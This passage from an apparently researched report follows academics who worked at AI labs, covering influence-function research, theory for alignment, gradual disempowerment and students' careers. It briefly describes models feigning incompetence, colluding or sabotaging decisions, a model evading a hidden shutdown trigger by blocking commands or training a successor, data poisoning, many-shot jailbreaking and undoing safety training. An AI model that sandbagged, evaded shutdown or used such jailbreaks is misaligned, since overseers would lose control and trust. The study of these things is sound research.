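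Grosse listed both Toronto and Anthropic as affiliations on this paper. He and Bae also helped write *What is your data worth to GPT?*, on using influence functions to value training data, with Sang Keun Choe and others. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which examines errors in methods that follow a model through training, cites both papers.

### Do the estimates work on large models?

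The strongest criticism came from Singapore Management University. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) undid the safety training of two models of about seven billion weights by fine-tuning them on harmless examples mixed with 20 harmful ones. They then gave each model harmful requests and checked whether the training example with the highest influence was one of the 20. The table shows how often it was for Llama 2, using two ways of computing influence and a much simpler method based on how similar the model's internal representations of the example and the request are.

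| Share of harmful examples | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, picking examples at random would have done about as well as DataInf and better than LiSSA. When a model explained how to commit insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential. Li and colleagues blamed errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since changing a model's weights may not change its behavior.

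The influence methods missed harmful examples that must have mattered a great deal, since fine-tuning on the harmless ones alone barely affected safety. This partly answers the objection that the test didn't measure influence. The test was based on the assumption that the most influential example must be of the same kind as the answer, and a search for similar texts is bound to do well on that. But a harmless list of instructions might help a model write a harmful one.

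Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, but their results count against it to some extent because the Anthropic study had found it about as accurate as LiSSA.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues responded from Toronto in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). They acknowledged that estimates using EK-FAC correlate only "modestly" with retraining, and argued that the main cause is the approximation of H⁻¹. Their method, ASTRA, makes repeated corrections as LiSSA does, but uses EK-FAC to guide them, so it needs hundreds instead of thousands. Stopping LiSSA too early distorts the directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and they found those directions essential for good estimates.

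ASTRA's correlation with retraining was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the estimates from several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a network of a type that EK-FAC handles badly, the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. These results are evidence against the claim that influence functions can't predict retraining at all. But 0.6 is still far from perfect, and the results don't show how well ASTRA would do on a model with billions of weights.

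Later critics have been more specific. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data, and it tests the effects of rewriting the influential examples instead. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran perhaps the cleanest test so far, training small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model that had seen those sentences learned the pattern or fact, influence functions should identify them as influential.

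On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also found no clear gain from EK-FAC over plain K-FAC. They report that Ruis and colleagues had earlier used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion weights and found a document supporting the right fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that stated a fact.

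These results make influence functions a poor tool for finding the source of a fact. They cast less doubt on the Anthropic study's broad findings, which came from patterns across many passages and four model sizes. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found the scores for single documents too noisy to use, so he grouped documents by topic and format. The grouped scores linked a test of social reasoning to literature and other topics. When he made the model forget the high-scoring topics, it did worse on the test than when it forgot randomly chosen documents on the same topics.

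### Software, benchmarks and safety work

Riedl used an open-weight model with a public training set, and a free software library called Bergson. *Bergson* (2026), by Lucia Quirke and colleagues, describes the library as working on models with billions of weights and including the first open version of unrolled differentiation that runs at scale. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another library for the same purpose. A university group can now do much of the work for which Grosse needed a company in 2023, at least on smaller models.

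Checking the results still takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and retraining to confirm its attributions took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Shared benchmarks such as DATE-LM let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone in a dispute over data could choose whichever method supports their side.

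Other methods compete with influence functions. MAGIC, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, estimates the effect of removing a training example more accurately but is hard to use for many queries at once. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly toward its own answer and slightly away from it, then check which training examples it now predicts better or worse.

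Safety researchers mostly want to trace bad behavior to its source. The Bergson team identified individual tokens in training data that taught a model hazardous biology, so that developers could remove or rewrite them. The usual formula can work poorly for this because it tends to pick out examples that share general themes with the query, as Kowal and colleagues found in *Concept Influence* (2026). They got better results by defining f as the strength of a particular concept inside the model.

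Attribution is hardest when no single document looks suspicious. A "student" model trained on another model's answers can inherit unwanted traits from it, even after researchers delete every answer that obviously shows them. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested ways to trace such traits in deliberately poisoned datasets and reported that a method called GradDiff could identify the hidden trait. Influence functions can also help attackers. Another project Rosser worked on used them to choose and alter training examples so that a model would misbehave, though this worked reliably only for image models.

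### Grosse's AI2050 project

Grosse's current plans extend beyond attribution to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Safety cases are the subject of his project as a 2024 Senior Fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. He expects future models to acquire potentially catastrophic abilities and thinks developers lack the algorithms they would need to demonstrate safety.

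The project has two parts. The first is to work out which of a model's properties changed during a given stage of training. This is close to what SOURCE does, but it starts from the training stage rather than from the behavior. The second is to find rare behaviors, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or to prove that their probability is below some limit. If a model does something terrible once in ten million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about one chance in a thousand of catching it. Grosse had already worked with Anthropic colleagues on forecasting rare behaviors, in the paper that Princeton students could choose to debate.

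Others are also working on rare behaviors. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of severe responses for a defined set of possible prompts. It worked on ten open-weight models and on commercial models that the researchers could only prompt. But they could check its accuracy only for behaviors common enough to find by ordinary sampling, and a safety case would need it most for rarer ones.

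### Whose work was it?

The formula came from statisticians, and K-FAC came from Toronto. Grosse's group had also published its account of what influence estimates measure before the Anthropic study. Anthropic had an assistant whose strange answers were worth explaining, and it provided the large models, their training text, the computing power and experienced engineers. Nelson Elhage, for example, is listed as the study's main contributor on infrastructure.

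Some of the study's contributions were intellectual. Grosse and colleagues had to adapt EK-FAC to the structure of language models and find a way to share gradients among queries, and they probably wouldn't have needed to do either for the networks they could train on campus. The finding that influence becomes more abstract with model size also depended on having a series of similar models, the largest with 52 billion weights, which a university group would have struggled to get in 2023. But within about three years, other researchers were applying influence methods to models with billions of weights, so Anthropic's contribution was probably to make this happen sooner.

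It is harder to tell what the lab role changed at Toronto. SOURCE addressed a limitation reported in the Anthropic study, which suggests that the experience influenced what the group worked on next. But the 2022 paper had already shown that unfinished training was a major cause of error, so the group might have developed SOURCE anyway. Grosse's purpose has changed more clearly. He worked on curvature in 2015 to make training faster, and now he uses it to look for the causes of dangerous behavior. As with his alignment course, it isn't clear how much Anthropic contributed to the change.

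## New research programmes after the lab: computing theory at Austin and society after AGI at Toronto

Aaronson and Duvenaud both changed research subject after their time at a lab. Aaronson had spent his career on quantum computing. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post that announced his leave, he planned to return after one year to teaching and "thinking about quantum stuff". He stayed at OpenAI for two years, and now runs a group at Austin that looks for ways to use theoretical computer science in alignment. Duvenaud, who was known for new kinds of neural network, now studies how people could lose control of their economies and governments even if every AI does as its users ask.

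### A theory consultancy in Austin

A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving funds the Austin group. When Aaronson announced the grant in 2025, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment. In his announcement, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he named three topics he had already thought about at OpenAI: the interpretability of neural networks, hidden triggers, and how models behave in situations unlike their training.

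Aaronson also described the group as a "consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. He advertises for problems as well as students because he finds it hard to identify questions that matter for alignment and a theorist could hope to answer.

A reader asked Aaronson why theory should matter to alignment when experiments had produced most of the recent progress in AI. He answered with an argument Ilya Sutskever had made when Aaronson joined OpenAI, that "we tried it and it worked" isn't good enough in safety because a method that controls today's models might fail on a much smarter one, when failure would matter most.

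### What OpenAI hoped to get from proof theory

A simple example makes OpenAI's hope that theorems about untrustworthy provers could help people check a smarter AI more plausible. A color-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend she doesn't trust tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colors differ, but otherwise has to guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

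The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this kind of questioning to a vast range of mathematical claims. OpenAI was also interested in two related results, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem. In MIP = NEXP, the checker can test even harder claims by cross-examining several provers who can't communicate, like suspects in separate rooms. By the PCP theorem, anyone can rewrite a mathematical proof so that a checker who reads only a few random bits will probably notice if it is wrong.

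When Aaronson met AI safety researchers in 2022, he found them keener on these theorems than he was. He credited much of their interest to Paul Christiano, who had worked with him on quantum money as an undergraduate at MIT. Christiano later helped start OpenAI's safety group and co-wrote a proposal for two AIs to debate in front of a human judge. By 2022 he had left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. When OpenAI gave Aaronson a reason to take up this work himself, he felt that he was following in his own student's footsteps.

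In the two-ball example, the woman can check every answer because she knows whether she swapped the balls. No one has found a question that tests the claim "this AI will do what I want" in a comparable way, and Aaronson suspects that stating the claim precisely is about 90% of the problem. In late 2025 he had no theorem to report but still hoped to do something exciting in this area.

### The no-coincidence question

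The group has made the most progress on a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has an explanation. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason. ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false.

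ARC's version is about reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another of the same length in a way that can always be undone. Suppose the strings are 30 bits long, and the question is whether any input ending in ten zeros produces an output that also ends in ten zeros. There are 2²⁰ such inputs, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has one chance in 1,024 of producing such an output, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

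Some circuits nevertheless have no hits. A circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ten ones, and anyone who looks at its design can see why it has no hits. ARC conjectures that every circuit with no hits has some structure that explains why, and that a short hint can point out that structure.

More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint, whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. For every circuit with no hits, some hint makes the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept. The 1% exception matters because if the program had to reject every circuit with hits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false.

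ARC cares about this because trained neural networks also have a very improbable property. They predict their training data far better than networks with random weights do. ARC wants to explain such properties completely. People don't have to be able to read the explanations, as long as a program can use them for tasks such as estimating the chance of a rare disaster. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave in surprising ways for no reason that anyone could ever check, and ARC might have to change its research direction.

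ARC believes the conjecture. Aaronson is skeptical, and thinks a circuit with the property may well have it for some "totally inscrutable" reason. He likes the question because either answer would show something about how far interpretability can go.

### Which random networks behave randomly

ARC used reversible circuits partly because random neural networks were hard to handle. A deep network with random weights may give almost the same output for every input, so it is no surprise if some kind of output never appears, and the question becomes pointless. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at Austin, and Aaronson worked out which networks avoid this problem.

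Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function, σ, to the total, z. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dunbar and Aaronson studied networks that are far wider than deep, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade. The totals in such a network are close to normally distributed.

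They then followed two different inputs through the network. If the correlation between their signals at one layer is k, the correlation at the next is

C(k) = (average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂)) / (average of σ(z)²)

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal numbers with correlation k. Applying C once per layer gives the correlation at any depth.

If the signals start out unrelated, k is 0 and the top of the fraction is the square of σ's average. ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and its square has an average of 1/2, so C(0) = (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.32. A single layer makes two unrelated signals look related because ReLU never gives a negative number. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes both its average and C(0) zero.

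The table follows two signals that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 1/√(2π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The correlation climbs toward 1 with plain ReLU, so a deep enough network hardly distinguishes one input from another. It falls toward 0 with the shifted version, and the network behaves more like a random function.

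Dunbar and Aaronson proved that this is the general rule. For a nonlinear activation function, the correlation tends to zero exactly when the function's average over a standard normal distribution is zero. The proof writes C(k) as a sum of powers of k with no negative coefficients, so its curve bends upward between 0 and 1. Since C(1) = 1, C(k) can equal k at no more than one other point in that range. Applying C repeatedly moves the correlation towards that point, or towards 1 if there isn't one. That point is zero only if C(0) = 0, which means that the function's average must be zero.

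In his December 2025 write-up of his talk, Aaronson mistakenly gives the amount to subtract from ReLU as 1/√π, which would make the average about −0.17 and always leave some correlation. He also wrongly lists the standard sigmoid as a function that works, though it runs from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The similar function tanh, which the paper names, runs from −1 to 1 and does work.

The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. It applies to untrained networks, which are very different from a working language model. It doesn't settle whether ARC's conjecture is true, and Dunbar and Aaronson take no side.

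Their restatement of the conjecture for neural networks may need a correction as well. In it, the network has n input bits and n outputs, and the property to check is that the outputs are never all negative. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of making all the outputs negative, so about 37% of random networks should have the property by luck. No checker could accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. In his talk Aaronson used 2n input bits, which makes the property extremely rare again.

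### Two more problems, and an admission

A developer could use a hidden trigger, like the ones Barak's students studied, to shut a model down in an emergency. The model would stop when it read a secret phrase, and cryptography would hide the phrase so well that the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that this is provably possible for some kinds of model. Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical problems with the argument.

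Even a perfectly hidden trigger might be useless, because the model could get around it without finding it. The model could run inside a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor without the trigger. Aaronson would like a precise definition of a trigger that a model could remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep.

The other problem came from Eric Neyman at ARC. The full record of a model's training might reveal more about the model than its final weights do, but the record is enormous. Neyman asked whether there is always an equally useful summary about as short as the model itself. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The training record is a huge number x, and the model is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, the product of two secret primes p and q. The task is to find the remainder when b is replaced by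 another base c. The remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) would be an ideal summary, but nobody knows how to compute it without first finding p and q.

These problems are well posed, but they don't form a research plan. In the same talk, Aaronson admitted that after a few years he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only cases where their way of thinking had helped or might help. He described the field's progress as almost entirely empirical. No answer to the no-coincidence question seems to have appeared in 2026 either. It may be too early to judge a group that was funded only in 2025, since theorists often need years to solve one hard problem. So far, the result with Dunbar is a careful first step on a question that someone else posed.

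### How Duvenaud changed his subject

Duvenaud's team at Anthropic tested whether models could feign incompetence, collude with one another or sabotage people's decisions. He explained this work in an October 2025 lecture at Toronto. According to the announcement, University of Toronto's *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* (2025), he would also discuss "control" techniques, which use some AIs to monitor and set traps for others. In the abstract, he wrote that the plan for avoiding AI disasters so far is mostly to test models under controlled conditions, and that this plan has obvious problems, both technical and in scope.

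The scope problem had bothered Duvenaud for some time. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he started on his new subject partly by asking people at several labs how an AGI would end up running the country if they succeeded in building one that did what they intended. He expected the government to demand a version that never refuses its orders, and to get it one way or another. It isn't clear whether he was at Anthropic when he asked.

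*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) developed the answer that Duvenaud now works on. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas contributed equally as first authors, and Duvenaud is the last of the six. None of them gave a frontier lab as an affiliation, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with the part about culture, so the argument is not solely something Duvenaud brought back from Anthropic.

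### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

The argument begins with the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, if very imperfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems can't work without people. Businesses need workers and customers, who are mostly the same people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labor about 60%.

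Governments also depend on taxpayers, on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials who use their own judgment. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. In culture, ideas have always needed human minds to spread, and an idea that did terrible harm to the people who held it tended to disappear with them.

In the next step, AI takes over these roles without anyone having to plan it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People may find an AI companion more patient than their friends. They also stop training for jobs they expect machines to do, which makes the machines more necessary. As each system depends less on people, the incentives for it to serve them weaken. Deliberate ways of steering it also weaken, since a strike, for example,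 achieves little if the employer can replace everyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct the others can move the problem somewhere else. For example, if wages collapse, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

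In the milder outcome, people would be rich but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have more ways to express themselves than ever but are marginal in the states around them. In the severe outcome, machines would outcompete people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities. Either could happen while each AI follows its instructions, so the usual work on alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues offer some ideas for slowing the process but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

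### The economists' objection

Economists often reply that this is the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work to do is fixed. They add that comparative advantage keeps people employable even if machines are better at everything. For example, if a machine is slightly better than people at writing reports and vastly better at designing engines, it should design engines while people write the reports.

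Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he thinks the cost and trouble of employing people could cancel the benefit. Suppose a machine writes 100 reports an hour and a person writes one. An hour of the person's work saves the machine 36 seconds. If machine time costs $5 an hour, the person's hour is worth 5 cents. If the machine needs a minute to explain the task or check the result, hiring the person is a loss even at a wage of zero. Duvenaud compares such workers to 12-year-olds, whom few businesses would want even for a dollar an hour.

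This is a good answer to the claim that people will always find paid work, but how soon it will apply is much less certain. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive, because machines might first have to become far better than people.

People could also lose their wages and still have an income. If they own the machines, they would get the profits and might be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. That example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they end up destitute. He also pointed out that ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI at the time. But he admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of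 such a large economy.

The objection he took most seriously was that loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and warn people, which he called the biggest reason for hope. He still had doubts, because people can see a disaster such as a world war approaching and fail to coordinate, and because governments may not let citizens have an AI that would help them organize against the government.

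Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a gradual disempowerment scenario that covers only the economic part of the argument, in which AI spreads through the economy until people without jobs can't afford to live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario along with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and groups both with accounts that assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

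### The post-AGI workshops

Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria on July 14, 2025, with support from Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists 13 talks from philosophy, law, political science and computer science. Most of the talks went online as short videos.

The most useful exchange was probably the disagreement between Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, and Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research group. MacInnes argued from history that competition over technology can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which the result can be stable and still preserve citizens' welfare in some conditions, such as when only two states are competing. The risk may therefore depend on the number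 of competitors. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University also presented data on how AI output influences what people write, which can then reinforce the same ideas.

Duvenaud thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a post-AGI future that respects human interests. He had hoped the workshop would make this lack of a plan obvious, but worried that it would instead "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation". He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

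A second workshop, planned for December 3, 2025, in San Diego alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS, had more prominent speakers. Four of the 12 came from frontier labs: Alex Tamkin from Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Michiel Bakker and Wil Cunningham from Google DeepMind. Bakker and Cunningham also had university posts. Some lab staff were therefore interested in the subject, even though it lies outside the labs' usual safety work.

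To make the subject measurable, some of Duvenaud's co-authors are also working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. But the same measurement can fit a good or a bad future. For example, Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases because a steep fall might mean that people had stopped meeting one another, but it might also mean that medicine had improved.

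He is involved in a more technical project, which trains language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. The researchers can then ask a model for newspaper headlines from 1940 and measure how much probability it gives to the real ones. If a way of questioning the model trained on old text works, they can try it on a current model to forecast the 2030s. The hard part is keeping later knowledge out of the training text. A document labeled 1930 that mentions genetic engineering, for example, almost certainly has the wrong date.

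### Did lab work narrow their research?

Aaronson's list of topics includes interpretability and hidden triggers, which companies also study. This gives some support to the reasonable fear that a professor who has worked at a lab will afterward see only the problems that labs see. But he uses proofs in a field that relies almost entirely on experiments, and the question his group has published on came from a nonprofit whose founder he had taught. He took up a new subject through his job at OpenAI and has continued his research on quantum computing.

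Duvenaud moved much further from his lab's agenda. He told 80,000 Hours that companies' safety commitments deal with sudden catastrophes, and that slower changes in society are basically beyond what one company can address. A company can still publish data on how people use its models, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index. Duvenaud still thinks that research on sudden loss of control, the concern of his earlier work, gets far too little investment. He considers the most likely future to be a period of gradual disempowerment followed by a faster takeover.

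Neither case closely matches the fear, though two cases can't settle whether it is justified. Both men had secure university jobs, and Duvenaud says tenure lets him pursue a direction that most people disagree with. He also says that the colleagues who think AGI may be near have mostly gone to the labs, and that many of those who remain are dismissive.

Their new subjects also need little from a lab, since proving a theorem about random networks or making an argument about taxes and voting takes almost no computing power. Grosse, whose research depends much more on large models, kept his post at Anthropic. This suggests that needing a company's resources may narrow a professor's choices more than having once worked there does. Among the work described here, only Duvenaud's forecasting project requires training language models. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, his small team was working with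 "pretty small models" throughout, and he hoped that someone with more time and money would take over the project.

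## Students, money and contacts that came with the professors

Aaronson and Duvenaud could take up new subjects without a lab's computers, but their students still need jobs, and a professor who knows people at OpenAI or Anthropic may be able to help. Much of that help is private, such as recommendation letters and emails asking a colleague at a lab to look at a student's work. Joint papers, internships, fellowships and coursework are easier to trace.

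### How a lab post can help a student

The clearest case is Cem Anil, Grosse's doctoral student and one of the three main authors of the 2023 influence functions study. By April 2024 he was working at Anthropic and was first author of its paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which Grosse and Duvenaud co-wrote. The paper showed that a model may answer a harmful question if the prompt first shows it hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers such questions. Anil, Grosse, Duvenaud and Bowman also worked on the company's October 2024 paper about tests for sabotage. A joint project shows a lab far more about how a student works than an interview can, because it lasts for months.

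Internships can do the same, but they don't require a professor with a role at a lab. Miranda Christ was a student researcher at Google when she worked on watermarks for open models, and none of the professors discussed here supervised her.

Fellowships depend even less on whom a student knows. At the end of 2024 Anthropic opened applications for its Fellows Program, which at first paid outsiders $2,100 a week for six months of safety research under its staff. The company later reported that over 40% of the first group had joined it full-time. MATS also pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It lists Duvenaud under forecasting, strategy and the effects of AI on society, so people outside Toronto can apply to work with him.

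Coursework is the most open route to employers. Barak's students put their projects online, where employers who have never met them can read their papers. For a student without contacts, that may help more than hearing a famous guest speaker.

Contacts may matter more now because large companies hire fewer new graduates. New graduates made up 7% of big technology companies' hires in 2024, less than half their share in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited by 爱范儿.

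### Where some of the students went

The table lists some of the former students, postdocs and junior researchers whose later jobs are public. It favors people who went somewhere well known. The last column compares each person's move with the professor's own time at a lab.

| Name | Worked with | Later position | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guodong Zhang | Grosse | Co-founder of xAI, 2023 | About the same time |
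| Cem Anil | Grosse | Anthropic, by 2024 | During |
| Will Grathwohl | Duvenaud | DeepMind, by 2022 | Before |
| Ricky Chen | Duvenaud | Meta, by 2022 | Before |
| David Rein | Bowman | METR (nonprofit), by 2025 | During |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Bowman | UK AI Security Institute (government), by 2025 | During |
| Jacob Pfau | Bowman | UK AI Security Institute (government), by 2025 | During |
| Julian Michael | Bowman | Scale AI, by 2025 | During |
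| Shi Feng | Bowman | George Washington University, by 2025 | During |
| Eric Wong | Madry | University of Pennsylvania, 2022 | Before |
| Shibani Santurkar | Madry | OpenAI, by 2024 | During |
| Saachi Jain | Madry | OpenAI, by 2025 | During |
| Andrew Ilyas | Madry | Stanford fellowship, by 2025 | During |
| Preetum Nakkiran | Barak | Apple, by 2023 | Probably before |
| Paul Christiano | Aaronson | OpenAI, 2017 | Before |
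| Sam Gunn | Aaronson | Doctorate at Berkeley, by 2023 | Before |

Only Anil, Santurkar and Jain joined the company where their professor was already working. Santurkar's case is less clear, because she finished her doctorate in 2021 and spent time at Stanford before going to OpenAI. Grathwohl and Chen had gone to large companies before Duvenaud went to Anthropic, so his students didn't need his lab role to get such jobs.

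Christiano joined OpenAI five years before Aaronson did, so here the student had contacts before the professor. In 2024 Christiano joined the government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

The five people from Bowman's group at New York University went to a nonprofit, a government institute, a company and a university. Others from the group may have gone to Anthropic, so these five moves don't rule out that his post there made a difference. Three of the five, Rein, Stickland and Michael, wrote GPQA with him in 2023, a well-known test of 448 science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. AI companies soon began quoting GPQA scores when they released new models, so a hiring manager could have known the three researchers' work without hearing from Bowman.

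### How many would have gone anyway

Most new AI PhD graduates now go into industry, whoever their supervisor is. In 2011, 40.9% went into industry and 41.6% into academia, according to figures from Stanford's annual AI Index cited by 爱范儿. By 2022, industry's share had risen to 70.7% and academia's had fallen to 20%.

Eight of a professor's ten doctoral students could take jobs in industry even if the professor's lab post had no influence on them. If each student independently had a 70.7% chance of going into industry, about 40% of such groups would send eight or more there by chance.

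A count of students who joined a particular lab would be harder to explain this way, because most industry jobs aren't at OpenAI or Anthropic. But both companies grew quickly in these years and recruited from the same few departments. The right base rate for a Toronto or MIT student in 2024 is therefore higher than the average for all AI doctorates, though nobody seems to know by how much.

The shift looks smaller in a broader group. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses job histories from the online career profiles of about 150,000 people who published computer science papers. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six large technology companies rose from 5% to 11%. The six include Google's parent company but not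 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Miserocchi and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on co-authorship. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Because papers with similar scores near the borderline can get different decisions, the researchers compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Their sample was about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

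Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Male students became more likely to join a top company, while female students became more likely to get a tenure-track job.

A student who writes a paper with Anthropic gets both a publication and a contact, and the publication would have helped even without the contact. The comparison of accepted and rejected authors assumes that those with similar records would otherwise have had similar careers, and it predates most hiring by frontier labs.

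Students choose their supervisors, too. Those who hope to work at Anthropic have a good reason to apply to Grosse, while those with no interest in industry have a reason to go elsewhere. Grosse's group could therefore send many people to Anthropic even if he never wrote a recommendation letter or made an introduction.

A better test would compare a professor's students from before and after the lab role with students of similar professors in the same department over the same years. It would also count students who applied to labs and didn't get in. With groups of perhaps five to ten doctoral students, even this test could detect only a large effect.

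There is better evidence that losing a professor affects students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 of them for companies and 62 to found startups. According to Ruff's summary in *From Campus to Community Part Two* (2026), a university produced fewer AI entrepreneurs after a tenured professor left. The effect was strongest for master's and doctoral students. This makes it more plausible that a professor's presence, and not just the quality of the students, affects what students do next, although founding a company isn't the same as getting a job at a lab.

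### Money for academic safety research

OpenAI has also paid for safety research at universities whose professors did not work for it. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, with backing from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants didn't need previous experience in alignment.

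One of these grants supported Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, doctoral students at Princeton, in their work on a 2024 paper. They and their colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets the model past those tokens can often get the rest. None of the professors who had gone to OpenAI were from Princeton, so a good proposal could apparently win OpenAI's money without one of them on the faculty.

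OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team five months after announcing the grants. Some company money for outside researchers has since gone through other organizations. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and support from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project in February 2026.

The returning professors are better known for grants from philanthropies than for grants from labs. Coefficient Giving funds Aaronson's group at Austin, and Schmidt Sciences made Grosse an AI2050 fellow. Both funders have some ties to the labs. Schmidt helped pay for OpenAI's grants, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. But both also support researchers who have never worked at a lab.

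A lab role may make a professor more attractive to such funders because it suggests the professor knows which safety problems matter in practice. But Aaronson and Grosse were prominent long before they joined a lab, which could also explain their funding. Comparing them with equally prominent applicants who were turned down would help separate the two explanations, but funders rarely publish those names.

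### Duvenaud's other posts

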